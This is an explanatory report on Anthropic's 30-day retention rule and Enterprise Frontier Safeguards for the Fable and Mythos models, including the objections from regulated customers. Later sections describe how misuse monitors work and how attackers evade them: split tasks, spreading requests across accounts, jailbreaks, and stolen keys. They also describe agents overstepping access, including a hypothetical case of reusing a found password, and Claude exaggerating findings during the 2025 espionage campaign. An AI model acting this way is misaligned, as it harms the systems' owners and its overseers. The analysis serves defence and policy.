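# Zero data retention and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1

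## What Anthropic announced with Fable 5.1

Zero data retention (ZDR) means that the provider of an AI model does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after returning the answers, apart from stated exceptions. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has long offered ZDR to some business customers. In June 2026, it did not offer ZDR for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and set a 30-day retention period for them. On 1 September 2026, it released a successor, Claude Fable 5.1, and announced two ways for business customers to avoid leaving a 30-day record with Anthropic. One is temporary permission to use Fable models with ZDR. The other is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which keeps records in cloud storage that the customer controls, where automated monitoring can search them for misuse.

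### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released the new model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the collection of test results published with the launch, describes them as two configurations with identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They therefore have the same underlying abilities but differ in the filters around the model. Any customer can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted, through one access programme for life scientists and another for cyber defenders, which is due to open to Mythos later. At launch, only organisations in the United States could get Mythos 5.1.

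The filters mostly redirect requests to other models. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the June version of Fable passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Fable 5.1 does the same with somewhat narrower filters. Anthropic now lets it look for vulnerabilities in software, but requests to write an exploit for a vulnerability, or to test a network by attacking it, still go to an Opus model, as do research questions in the life sciences. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters in these fields, for users whose work needs them.

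Anthropic uses the filters because its testers judged that, without them, the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The testers also measured stronger cyber capabilities than in any model the company had released before. The filters deal with one request at a time, so the 30-day rule is meant to let Anthropic find misuse spread over many requests. The rule applies to both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic calls the models under the rule "Covered Models", and it added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list in November 2026.

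Retention also matters more for a model like this than for a chatbot, because the record can include all the company information the model comes across as it works. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, markets Fable 5.1 for work that runs for hours. Willing (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that an AI agent (a model that carries out a task step by step with software tools) can come across far more of a company's information than a model that reads one customer service transcript.

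### Prompts, outputs, inference and retention

A prompt is everything a customer sends to the model, including the question and any documents, code or earlier conversation that go with it. The output, or completion, is what the model returns. Inference is the computation that turns the prompt into the output, and Claude's runs on servers in a data centre.

If a bank analyst asks Claude to summarise a loan file, the whole file goes to the data centre as part of the prompt and stays in the servers' memory during inference. After returning the summary, the provider may store the prompt and output on disk for a month, or it may discard them. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a promise about data stored on disk, known as data "at rest". A bank with ZDR still sends the loan file outside its own network, and the provider's machines still process all of it.

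Retention is also separate from training. Anthropic says that it never trains on business customers' data without their explicit permission, whether or not it has kept the data. If that is right, a 30-day record puts confidentiality at stake, meaning who holds the text and who might read it.

### Ordinary ZDR and its exceptions

Before Fable, companies had to ask Anthropic for ZDR, and they still do for its other models. Anthropic grants it to some enterprise customers of its API, the interface through which a customer's own software sends requests to Claude. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that customers apply through the sales team and that Anthropic enables ZDR for each organisation separately, so a second organisation under the same account does not inherit it. The documentation now calls this arrangement "Legacy ZDR" to distinguish it from the version that comes with EFS.

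Coverage depends on how the customer reaches Claude:

| Way of using Claude | Does ordinary ZDR apply? |
|---|---|
| Standard requests through the Claude API | Yes, with Anthropic's approval |
| Claude Code (a programming tool) with a company's API key | Yes, under the same arrangement |
| Claude Code through a Claude Enterprise subscription | Only under a separate offering for qualified accounts |
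| Claude Platform on AWS, and Claude on Google Cloud where Anthropic manages the service | Yes, on request |
| Amazon Bedrock, and Claude on Google Cloud where Google manages the service | The cloud provider's own terms apply |
| Chat apps for business teams, the Claude Console, Claude for Excel | No |
| Consumer plans such as Free, Pro and Max | No |

The separate offering for Claude Code on Claude Enterprise is much the same. Under its terms, Anthropic's *Zero Data Retention*, Anthropic handles prompts and responses in real time and does not store them afterwards. A customer's administrators cannot turn the offering on themselves.

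Some features of covered products cannot work without storing data. If a customer uploads a document through the Files API, Anthropic keeps it until the customer deletes it or it reaches an expiry date. Batch processing, which runs many requests in the background, retains data for 29 days, and the containers in which Claude runs code can hold data for up to 30 days. When a customer asks for answers in a fixed format, Anthropic may cache the description of the format for up to 24 hours, but not the prompt or the answer. In most cases, ZDR customers can still use features that store data, but the ZDR arrangement does not cover the data those features store. Developers may not notice this when they call such a feature, so a company with ZDR has to monitor its own use of the API.

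Other exceptions are outside the customer's control. Anthropic may keep prompts and outputs where the law requires it or where it needs them to combat misuse. Automated safety systems also screen requests under ZDR, and if they flag a chat or session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs from it for up to two years. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automated filters that sort traffic into harmless and suspect, even for ordinary requests whose text it does not keep.

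So "zero" was never quite literal, even for the older models. The fair comparison for what Anthropic offered in September is ordinary ZDR as it stood, including the two-year exception. Some possible objections to the new options also apply to the old arrangement.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic suspended zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the 30-day retention rule applies on every platform that offers these models. Customers with ZDR kept it for other models.

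### The two options of 1 September

Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 partly as an answer to customers' complaints about price, data retention and overzealous safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* similarly described the package as an effort to keep customers. As immediate relief on retention, Anthropic is letting customers who are eligible for EFS use Fable 5.1 and the older Fable 5 with zero data retention until EFS is ready. It later extended this temporary permission to Fable 5.2. The permission covers only the storage and review of data, so the real-time filters stay on and Anthropic's usage rules still apply. Anthropic describes the permission as a transition and may withdraw it.

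EFS is the permanent arrangement. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it designed the system with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 customers, many of them in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. The records needed for monitoring are still kept, but customers can store them in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems check the records for signs of serious misuse and send any alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. EFS was still some months away at the time of the announcement, and reached public beta in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

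The two options differ more than their joint announcement suggests. Under the temporary permission, there is normally no stored record to search, so Anthropic gives up, for selected customers, the monitoring it called necessary in June. Under EFS, records exist and monitoring continues, yet Anthropic promises "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". That is a strong claim for a system built around keeping records, and its accuracy depends on who can open them and when.

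### Two mistakes in the press coverage

Early reports made two errors that would matter to a company deciding whether it can use these models. First, the headline of Willing's article for the trade publication CX Today said that Anthropic had dropped the retention requirement for Mythos as well as Fable 5.1. Anthropic's announcement, which the article quotes, offers ZDR only for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Covered Models* temporarily permits it for Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, but not for any version of Mythos. A likely reason is that Mythos answers some requests that Fable's filters block, so Anthropic has more cause to want a record of its use.

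Thirty-day retention remains the default for every Covered Model, so "drops" is too strong a word for Fable as well. A customer can avoid the default only with Anthropic's express authorisation or through EFS. Mythos customers can also use EFS, at least on paper, since Anthropic's documentation lists the Mythos models among those available to eligible organisations under EFS.

The second mistake concerns where the model runs. EFS moves the stored records of activity into the customer's cloud account, while inference stays with Anthropic or with a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with lower costs* (2026) wrongly says that the new option lets customers run Anthropic's models on their own infrastructure, without sending data outside it. In the bank example, the loan file still leaves the bank's network every time the analyst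 asks a question, but the copy that remains afterwards belongs to the bank, in storage that the bank controls. The Stack correctly reported at the time that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but can do so in their own cloud.

It is an easy mistake to make. A company that uses Claude through Amazon may rent storage from Amazon too, so the model and the records can both sit in Amazon's data centres, and both are loosely "in the customer's cloud". But the company controls the storage account, with its access rules and encryption keys, and it does not control the machines that run Claude. A firm whose rules forbid it to send certain data to any outside processor gains nothing from EFS. (Business Today also calls Fable 5.1 the "less restrictive version" of the two. That is true of who may use it and false of what it will answer.)

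On 12 November 2026, Anthropic opened a private beta of self-hosted Claude Managed Agents, which is closer to what Business Today had described. Managed Agents is a service for building and running AI agents, and until then Anthropic had operated most of it. In the new version, described in Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026), the customer runs the harness (the program that directs the agent and calls the model), the sandboxes in which the agent's code executes, and the database that holds the history of each session. The agent's passwords and access keys also stay with the customer. Pogorelec (2026) noted in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* that Claude still runs outside the customer's network, so prompts leave the network and completions come back. The requests go to Anthropic, to a cloud provider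 or through the customer's own gateway. Those that reach Anthropic fall under the same retention terms as any other API request, so an existing ZDR arrangement covers them, but with a Fable model the 30-day rule applies unless the customer has one of the September options.

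## The 30-day retention rule and the customers who could not accept it

The 30-day rule that came with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 affected only business customers with ZDR, because Anthropic already stored everyone else's prompts and outputs. Those customers included banks, law firms and healthcare companies, and laws and contracts limit who may hold or read their data. Many objected, but Anthropic kept the rule for almost three months before offering them an alternative.

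### What happens to a prompt under the rule

Suppose a bank with ZDR wants its analysts to summarise loan files with Fable 5. The bank must first switch retention on, or the requests will fail. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* says that requests to a Covered Model return an error if they come from an organisation or workspace with ZDR. (A workspace is a subdivision of a customer's account with its own retention setting.) A customer that buys directly from Anthropic can switch retention on for one workspace and keep ZDR in the others.

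From then on, Anthropic or the bank's cloud provider stores every loan file, question and summary for 30 days. Automated safety systems check the stored text for harmful content. They can also compare requests made at different times, which is Anthropic's reason for keeping the text.

Anthropic says that, by default, none of its staff can read the data it stores. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, and only through a "controlled access path", for example after automated systems flag it for potential harm. A log records each access, and the reviewers cannot change the log or suppress entries. Eligible customers can also manage their own encryption keys and get audit logs of access to their data.

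After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the text automatically unless the law requires otherwise or its safety systems have flagged the text. Anthropic can keep flagged text for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Ordinary ZDR has the same two-year exception. If a safety system flags a loan file by mistake, Anthropic may keep the file for much longer than 30 days and a reviewer may read it. Anthropic calls such cases rare but gives no number.

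Anthropic promised stricter limits on the first day than it did later. Under the June version of its policy, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, staff could read a conversation only if the systems flagged it for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. The reviewers' tools prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading anything. Anthropic could keep text beyond 30 days only if it was part of a safety investigation or the law required it.

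By July, Anthropic had cut the word "serious" and the sentence about exporting and copying from the passage, and had made a flag one example of how a review might start. An automated flag was now enough for Anthropic to keep text past 30 days. Anthropic's practice may not have changed, and the new wording may just describe it more accurately. But a bank's lawyers have to work from the wording, and each of these edits gives Anthropic more discretion. Anthropic's separate list of Covered Models still makes the exception only for a "safety investigation", so its documents are inconsistent about when it may keep text for longer.

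Companies also describe the 30 days differently. Anthropic says "at least 30 days" in its list of Covered Models. AWS, which sells Claude through its Bedrock service, wrote "30-day retention" in its launch post. GitHub (2026), which offers Fable 5 in its Copilot programming assistant, said that Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for "up to 30 days" and then deletes them. "At least" is the most accurate, given the exceptions. A customer who read only GitHub's notice would wrongly think that even flagged text is deleted within 30 days.

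### Customers for whom nothing changed

The rule did not affect consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored what people typed into them. It also did not affect businesses on standard retention, the normal arrangement for companies that have not negotiated ZDR. These businesses had nothing to configure and could use the new models as soon as Anthropic offered them.

ZDR does not cover the chat app or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, so many firms with ZDR were also on standard retention for part of their work. A bank could have ZDR for software its developers built on Claude while standard retention applied to its staff's use of the chat app. For such a bank, the rule mattered for the work it had deliberately routed through ZDR, which was presumably its most sensitive.

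A customer could also refuse the rule and keep using Anthropic's other models, but would lose access to the strongest one. That loss matters more as the gap in capability between Fable and the other models grows.

### How a model becomes a Covered Model

Anthropic decides which models the rule applies to. It may designate a Covered Model when a model's capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if someone misuses them. Its examples are software engineering, agentic work, scientific reasoning and cybersecurity. By November 2026, the list had six models:

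| Date of designation | Generally available | Approved partners only |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
| 31 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic refers to "capability thresholds" but attaches no figures to them in the list, so a customer cannot tell from a benchmark score whether the rule will apply to the next model. Nor is it clear whether the rule will apply to cheaper models once they match Fable 5. The policy extends to future models "with similar capabilities", which suggests that it would eventually cover Anthropic's mid-range models too. But the definition also requires a step up from earlier generations, and a cheaper model that only matches last year's best would not meet that requirement. Whether a firm can keep avoiding the rule by staying one tier down depends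 on which reading Anthropic adopts.

### What the customers' own rules required

When Anthropic asked customers about their concerns, many said they must follow rules about who may see certain information, such as legally privileged material, non-public information and drug safety reports. Most of these rules make the customer responsible for who gets access, and under the 30-day rule the customer no longer decided that alone. Few of the rules flatly forbid a supplier to store data.

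In the United States, for example, the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to client information (Rule 1.6). Under Rule 1.1, on competence, lawyers should also keep up with the risks of the technology they use. Lutkus (2026), an attorney, argued in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* that a lawyer who uses Fable for privileged work now has to do so knowing that Anthropic keeps the text. Lutkus accepted that the limits on access offer some protection but did not think them equivalent to storing nothing.

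For law firms, human review is a harder issue than storage, because they already keep client documents with outside email and cloud providers. Attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's confidential communications with a lawyer out of court, can lapse if someone discloses them to an outsider. Courts have generally made exceptions for outsiders who help the lawyer do the work. It is less clear how a court would treat an Anthropic employee who reads a flagged memo for Anthropic's safety purposes.

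Lutkus overstated the problem when he wrote that many organisations had set up Fable with ZDR and wrongly assumed that Anthropic was not storing their prompts. As he correctly explained, Anthropic's servers reject requests to Fable from organisations with ZDR. More likely, a developer switched retention on to use the new model and did not tell the legal department.

Banks have a similar problem with information that could move markets, such as an unannounced takeover. Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires broker-dealers to maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of material non-public information. In practice, a bank lets only named people see each deal's documents and keeps those documents from its traders. Section 15(g) does not ban an outside supplier from storing the documents, but a reviewer at Anthropic would not be on the bank's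 list, and the bank could not choose the reviewer. Customers told Anthropic that their own staff, who already have the training and clearance, had to review flagged material.

Health data is the case in which the rules conflicted most directly. HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of medical records, lets a hospital or insurer pass identifiable patient information to a supplier only under a written contract called a business associate agreement (BAA). HIPAA does not require zero retention, and a BAA can cover a supplier that stores records. Anthropic's own BAA now covers several set-ups with standard retention:

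| Set-up | Does Anthropic's BAA cover it? | Can it use Covered Models? |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA-ready API, standard retention | Yes | Yes |
| Regular API with ZDR | Yes | No |
| Regular API, standard retention | No | Yes |
| Chat on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan with ZDR | Yes | No |
| Claude Code and Cowork run locally, with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration | Yes | Yes |
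| Claude Code and Cowork with standard retention and no HIPAA configuration | No | Yes |

In the summer, a hospital's programmers could not use Fable 5 in Claude Code under a BAA. Aptible, which sells hosting for health software, listed Claude Code as eligible for a BAA only with ZDR, and noted that Fable 5 was unavailable under ZDR. IntuitionLabs quoted Anthropic's statement that no configuration gave BAA-covered access to Covered Models in Claude Code or Cowork. Anthropic has since added the HIPAA configuration, which solves this problem for Claude Code and Cowork when they run locally. A customer that wants both HIPAA-ready API access and ZDR for Claude Code still needs two separate organisations with Anthropic, and the BAA does not apply to Claude bought through another company's cloud.

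### The work of adding a data vendor

Other objections were more about paperwork than secrecy. Companies told Anthropic that taking on another "trusted data vendor" means notifying all their customers, updating contracts and meeting internal requirements for storing and auditing the data. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, makes part of this compulsory. Under Article 28, a company that handles data on a client's behalf needs the client's authorisation before it brings in another company, known as a sub-processor. If the authorisation is general, the company must tell the client about each change to its sub-processors and give the client a chance to object.

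This burden fell mainly on firms that reached Claude through a cloud provider. Firms that bought directly from Anthropic already had it as a supplier and had to revise their terms. But many Bedrock customers had chosen the service because it kept their data away from model developers. Securosis, a security research firm, wrote in the week of the launch that Anthropic had become a sub-processor with access to these customers' inputs and outputs. It said they would need to amend their data agreements, update their lists of sub-processors and review their legal basis for each use.

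Securosis also found that customers could not get a clear answer about where the records were kept. AWS said the data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic said data from Bedrock stayed in the customer's AWS environment. Securosis suggested that both could be true if the files sat on Amazon's machines and Anthropic's systems and reviewers read them there. That may be right, but a compliance officer would need confirmation before approving the arrangement. For Fable 5.1, AWS has since said that it keeps the data and carries out the human review within its own boundary.

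A stored record can also reach people whom neither company intended. Securosis raised the CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can demand data from US companies even when it is stored abroad. European customers of Bedrock were already within the law's reach because Amazon is an American company, but under ZDR there was usually no stored text to demand. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* describes a 2025 court order in the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, which required OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that customers with ZDR were unaffected because it had never had their data. I find this the strongest practical argument for ZDR, since it does not depend on distrusting Anthropic.

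### The reaction from June to August

The first big refusal came from Microsoft, which itself offers Claude through its Foundry service. On 10 June, Reuters relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers evaluated the retention terms. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* described the worry that, if Anthropic's systems flagged a conversation, customer data or company details in it could become accessible to a rival during an investigation. Both accounts rely on The Verge's unnamed sources and concern a temporary measure. On 9 June, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had added Fable 5 to Copilot. GitHub left the model off by default for business customers and treated an administrator's decision to switch it on as acknowledgement of the retention requirement.

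Two days later, on 12 June, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers after the US government ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with the 30-day rule still in force. Weak adoption in June is therefore poor evidence of how customers responded to the rule, since the model was unavailable for more than half of the month.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements that companies had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. It also warned that a company's software suppliers could start using Fable overnight, so a bank that had refused the model might still have its data sent there by a supplier. Forrester recommended stricter risk assessments for such suppliers and contracts that cover logging and retention.

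Forrester was less convincing on government access. It noted that the 30-day window "lines up" with a White House executive order, and concluded that safety monitoring and potential government visibility were now adjacent. But by Forrester's own description, the order set up a voluntary framework for companies to share their models with the government before release, which is different from sharing customers' prompts.

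Securosis directed most of its anger at Amazon. A single command could switch on data sharing for a whole AWS account, and anyone with the right key could run it before the security team had heard of the feature. At launch, Amazon published instructions for turning sharing on, but it didn't publish guidance on blocking it until later. A security team that accepted retention could still have objected to this.

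Some refusals came from outside regulated industries. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because this would have exposed its private questions. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses also declined to use the model, but gives no count.

Aaron Levie, chief executive of the document-storage company Box, said on an earnings call in August that the lack of ZDR meant less adoption of Fable, because customers had to go through separate exception handling to use it (Constellation Research, *Box CEO Levie says model prices falling, excited about open weight options*). Box normally requires ZDR for models it makes generally available on its platform. Levie guessed that Anthropic would change course once it saw the effect on its revenue.

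In a risk report that month, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a rival system that it said would detect such misuse without giving up ZDR.

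The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would let business customers keep the 30-day records in their own cloud. Deborah Sophia of Reuters reported the same plan later that day, citing a source familiar with the matter. The Stack reported that Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm it on X. Anthropic had been working on the change for months, so OpenAI's preview cannot have prompted the design, though it may have affected when the news came out.

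On 1 September, Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the retention policy a "big unforced error". That is a fair commercial judgement, at least if Levie's experience was typical, but neither he nor Constellation gave figures for lost sales. Customers were also complaining about price, so it is hard to tell how much business Anthropic lost because of retention alone. Anthropic's risk report shows that it expected to lose business and thought the security benefit was worth it, so "error" is misleading if it implies an oversight.

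### The security chiefs who supported retention

Some customers publicly backed Anthropic. Hacker News user lebovic preserved a launch-day copy of the policy in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, with endorsements from two chief information security officers. Fermin Serna of Databricks, a data and AI company, strongly supported bringing "this new class of safeguards" to the industry. Matthew Kemmelhar of the payments company Stripe argued that using AI for defence matters more as it gets better at finding security holes. He also praised Anthropic for being open about how it handles and retains data. Later copies of the policy omit both endorsements.

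Their position makes sense because a security chief has to protect the company from attackers who may be using the same model, and a supplier that watches for such attackers helps with that. Monitoring can also protect the customer's own account. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen customer credentials, which are hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. Without that monitoring, a company with ZDR might not discover the theft until it sees unexpected charges on its bill.

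The endorsements were narrower than their placement implied. Serna supported the safeguards and Kemmelhar supported the transparency, but neither said their company would give up ZDR for its own sensitive data. In September, Stripe also welcomed EFS, saying it would let the company use Covered Models while keeping the logs in its own AWS environment. A firm can want records kept for security and still prefer to hold them itself.

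### Whom Anthropic consulted

Anthropic spent months consulting more than 100 customers to develop EFS, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* reported. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said the talks took hundreds of hours, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an interview with CNBC. They included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as systemically important to the global economy. Comcast, KPMG, Mastercard, Salesforce and Visa all took part.

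The banks worked partly through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Eight of its members helped Anthropic define what a systemically important bank would need before running the most capable models. They discussed who holds the data and the encryption keys, what automated review can access, and when, if ever, a person may look at the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reported that Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, was among those who said they had helped shape the result.

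According to Anthropic, these companies wanted to hold the records themselves and have their own staff review anything suspicious, but they did not ask it to stop monitoring. They already monitor their own employees for insider threats and wanted help doing the same for AI agents. This is why Anthropic could accommodate them and still keep the 30-day retention period.

It is also what one would expect from this group. Anthropic chose the participants, mostly large buyers with security departments, existing cloud accounts and a strong wish to use the model. A company that objected to any monitoring by its AI supplier had less reason to spend months designing a better form of monitoring. Anthropic's announcement names no regulator or privacy organisation among those it consulted, nor anyone representing the patients, legal clients and account holders whose information is in the records. A small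 law practice has the same duty of confidentiality as a large one but may have nobody to run the storage or investigate the alerts.

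## Why misuse detection needs records kept over time

Anthropic justifies both the 30-day rule and the monitoring in EFS by arguing that some misuse looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. Simple statistics support this in principle. How much a 30-day record helps in practice is harder to judge, because Anthropic has published cases but no measurements.

### Two layers of monitoring

The first layer is a set of classifiers that check each exchange in real time. They are separate from the model that answers the customer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them as versions of Claude prompted or trained to recognise particular kinds of harm, and several can run at once during a conversation. When the classifiers pass a Fable request to an Opus model, the user gets a notice. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that these transfers happened in fewer than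 5% of sessions and that some of the transferred requests would be harmless.

Real-time classifiers can run under ZDR because they read the prompt while it is in the server's memory and need nothing on disk. A prompt usually includes the earlier turns of its conversation, so a classifier may also detect an attack that builds up within one conversation. But it cannot connect that conversation with one that the same person held yesterday or from another account.

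Cross-request monitoring, the second layer, analyses stored traffic to make those connections. In hierarchical summarisation, a technique Anthropic described in 2025, a system summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for signs of trouble across the account. Anthropic uses it to find misuse such as automated influence operations, where each post may look innocent and only the volume and coordination are suspicious. Its investigators also compare an account's activity with typical usage to spot unusual spikes. Both techniques need some record of past traffic, which in EFS is a rolling window.

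Anthropic also relies on the second layer to make up for failures in the first. Before releasing Fable 5, it ran a bug bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the filters for almost any request. They found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale, which depends on being able to see the earlier attempts.

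### Threats that single requests hide

In the simplest case, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A filter that keeps no record of earlier prompts evaluates each one in isolation.

An attacker can also divide a harmful project into tasks that look harmless. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) give the example of fraudsters who used AI models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. Any applicant might draft a cover letter or prepare an interview answer, so the fraud shows up only when someone looks at the requests together. Brown and colleagues found that misuse divided this way is hard to detect from individual prompts, and that monitors with a memory of earlier queries are promising but far from reliable.

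Records kept over time can also protect innocent customers from false alarms. *TwinGate* (2026), which proposes a defence that links requests over time, cites evidence that filters without memory both miss attacks spread across requests and wrongly flag complicated legitimate work. A request to probe a server looks less alarming alongside records of three weeks' routine maintenance on that server. Anthropic gave reducing false positives as one of its reasons for the 30-day rule.

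A thief who has a company's API key (the secret code that identifies the company's software to Claude) can send requests that appear to come from a trusted customer. The only signs of the theft may be that the requests come at odd hours, in unusual numbers, or on subjects the company has never asked about.

The last threat, which can arise without an attacker, is that an AI agent may go beyond what its user intended, for example by exploiting a software vulnerability to get into an internal database or another company's systems, as Pogorelec noted in describing what EFS looks for. In a hypothetical case, an employee asks an agent to repair a broken sales report. The agent comes across a colleague's password in a file, and hours later a second agent working on the same task uses it to open a payroll database. Reading files and opening databases are both normal steps in such work. The problem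 is that the second agent used a password the first one found, and the two steps may be in separate sessions.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, so they are weak evidence of how often agents overstep in customers' ordinary work.

### An invented example

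Suppose a classifier's warnings are too unreliable to justify blocking anything. It flags 1% of a normal customer's requests and 5% of an attacker's. Anthropic is monitoring 10,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to attackers, and each account sends 200 requests in a month. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A single flagged request is weak evidence of misuse. Over the month, the signal flags about 20,000 normal requests and about 100 from attackers, so only about one flag in 200 comes from an attacker. Anyone who investigated each flag separately would spend nearly all their time on innocent customers.

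Counting the flags for each account works much better. Over 200 requests, a normal customer produces 2 flags on average and an attacker produces 10. The normal customer's count has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 1.4, which is how far it typically varies from 2 by chance. Ten flags is therefore more than five standard deviations above the normal average.

That sounds like near-certainty, and on a bell curve chance would produce such a result less than once in 100 million tries. But counts this small do not follow a bell curve. The exact probability that a normal customer gets 10 or more flags is about 1 in 25,000, which is still low but starts to matter when there are thousands of customers. The number of false alarms depends on where Anthropic sets the threshold:

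| Flags needed for an alert | Attackers caught, out of 10 | False alarms among 9,990 normal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 9.4 | 160 |
| 8 or more | 7.9 | 10 |
| 10 or more | 5.5 | 0.4 |

These are averages for one month. A threshold of 10 produces a false alarm about once every two and a half months, but it misses nearly half of the attackers, because an attacker who averages 10 flags will often get 8 or 9. Catching almost all of them means investigating 160 innocent customers a month.

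Detection would be harder in real traffic, mainly because normal customers differ from one another. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 accounts belong to security firms whose legitimate work sets off the signal as often as an attack does. About 55 of them would reach 10 flags each month, ten times the number of attackers caught. Most false alarms would then come from these firms, and a larger sample would not help, since their flags would accumulate as fast as the attackers'. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) makes the broader point that detection quality depends on how rare attacks are and how much they overlap with normal traffic.

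Attackers can also adapt. If an attacker spreads the 200 requests over 20 accounts, each account gets half a flag on average and none stands out. The monitoring then has to link the 20 accounts. A thief with a stolen key can instead hide among the owner's requests. If the owner sends 2,000 requests that month and the thief adds 200, the expected total is 30 flags, compared with 22 for 2,200 normal requests. The difference is only 1.7 standard deviations, and an excess that large happens fairly often by chance.

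### How long a record, and a record of what?

The example supports keeping some record, but it does not show that the record must last 30 days. If the attacker sends all 200 requests in one afternoon, records from that afternoon are enough. Longer records matter for slow attacks. An attacker who spreads 200 requests evenly over a month sends about seven a day and sets off the signal once every three days, so a system that deletes its records every midnight will almost never hold two flags at once.

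In the example, a running count of flags for each account would be enough, so Anthropic wouldn't need to keep what anyone wrote. Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers, even under ordinary ZDR. Storing whole prompts and outputs therefore has to be justified by uses that a count can't serve.

There are at least three good reasons to keep the text of past traffic, and they are also why the record is so sensitive. Anthropic can search old traffic for a type of attack it learned about only last week, which is presumably part of what it means by saying the data will help it defend against new jailbreaks. It can notice that several accounts are asking about the same target. Anthropic or the customer can also check what a security firm was doing and clear the firm of suspicion.

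### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's best-known example of an attack split into harmless-looking parts predates the 30-day rule. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

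The operators built a system around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate when considered alone. The operators also pretended to work for real cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. By Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an actual break-in. (Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results.)

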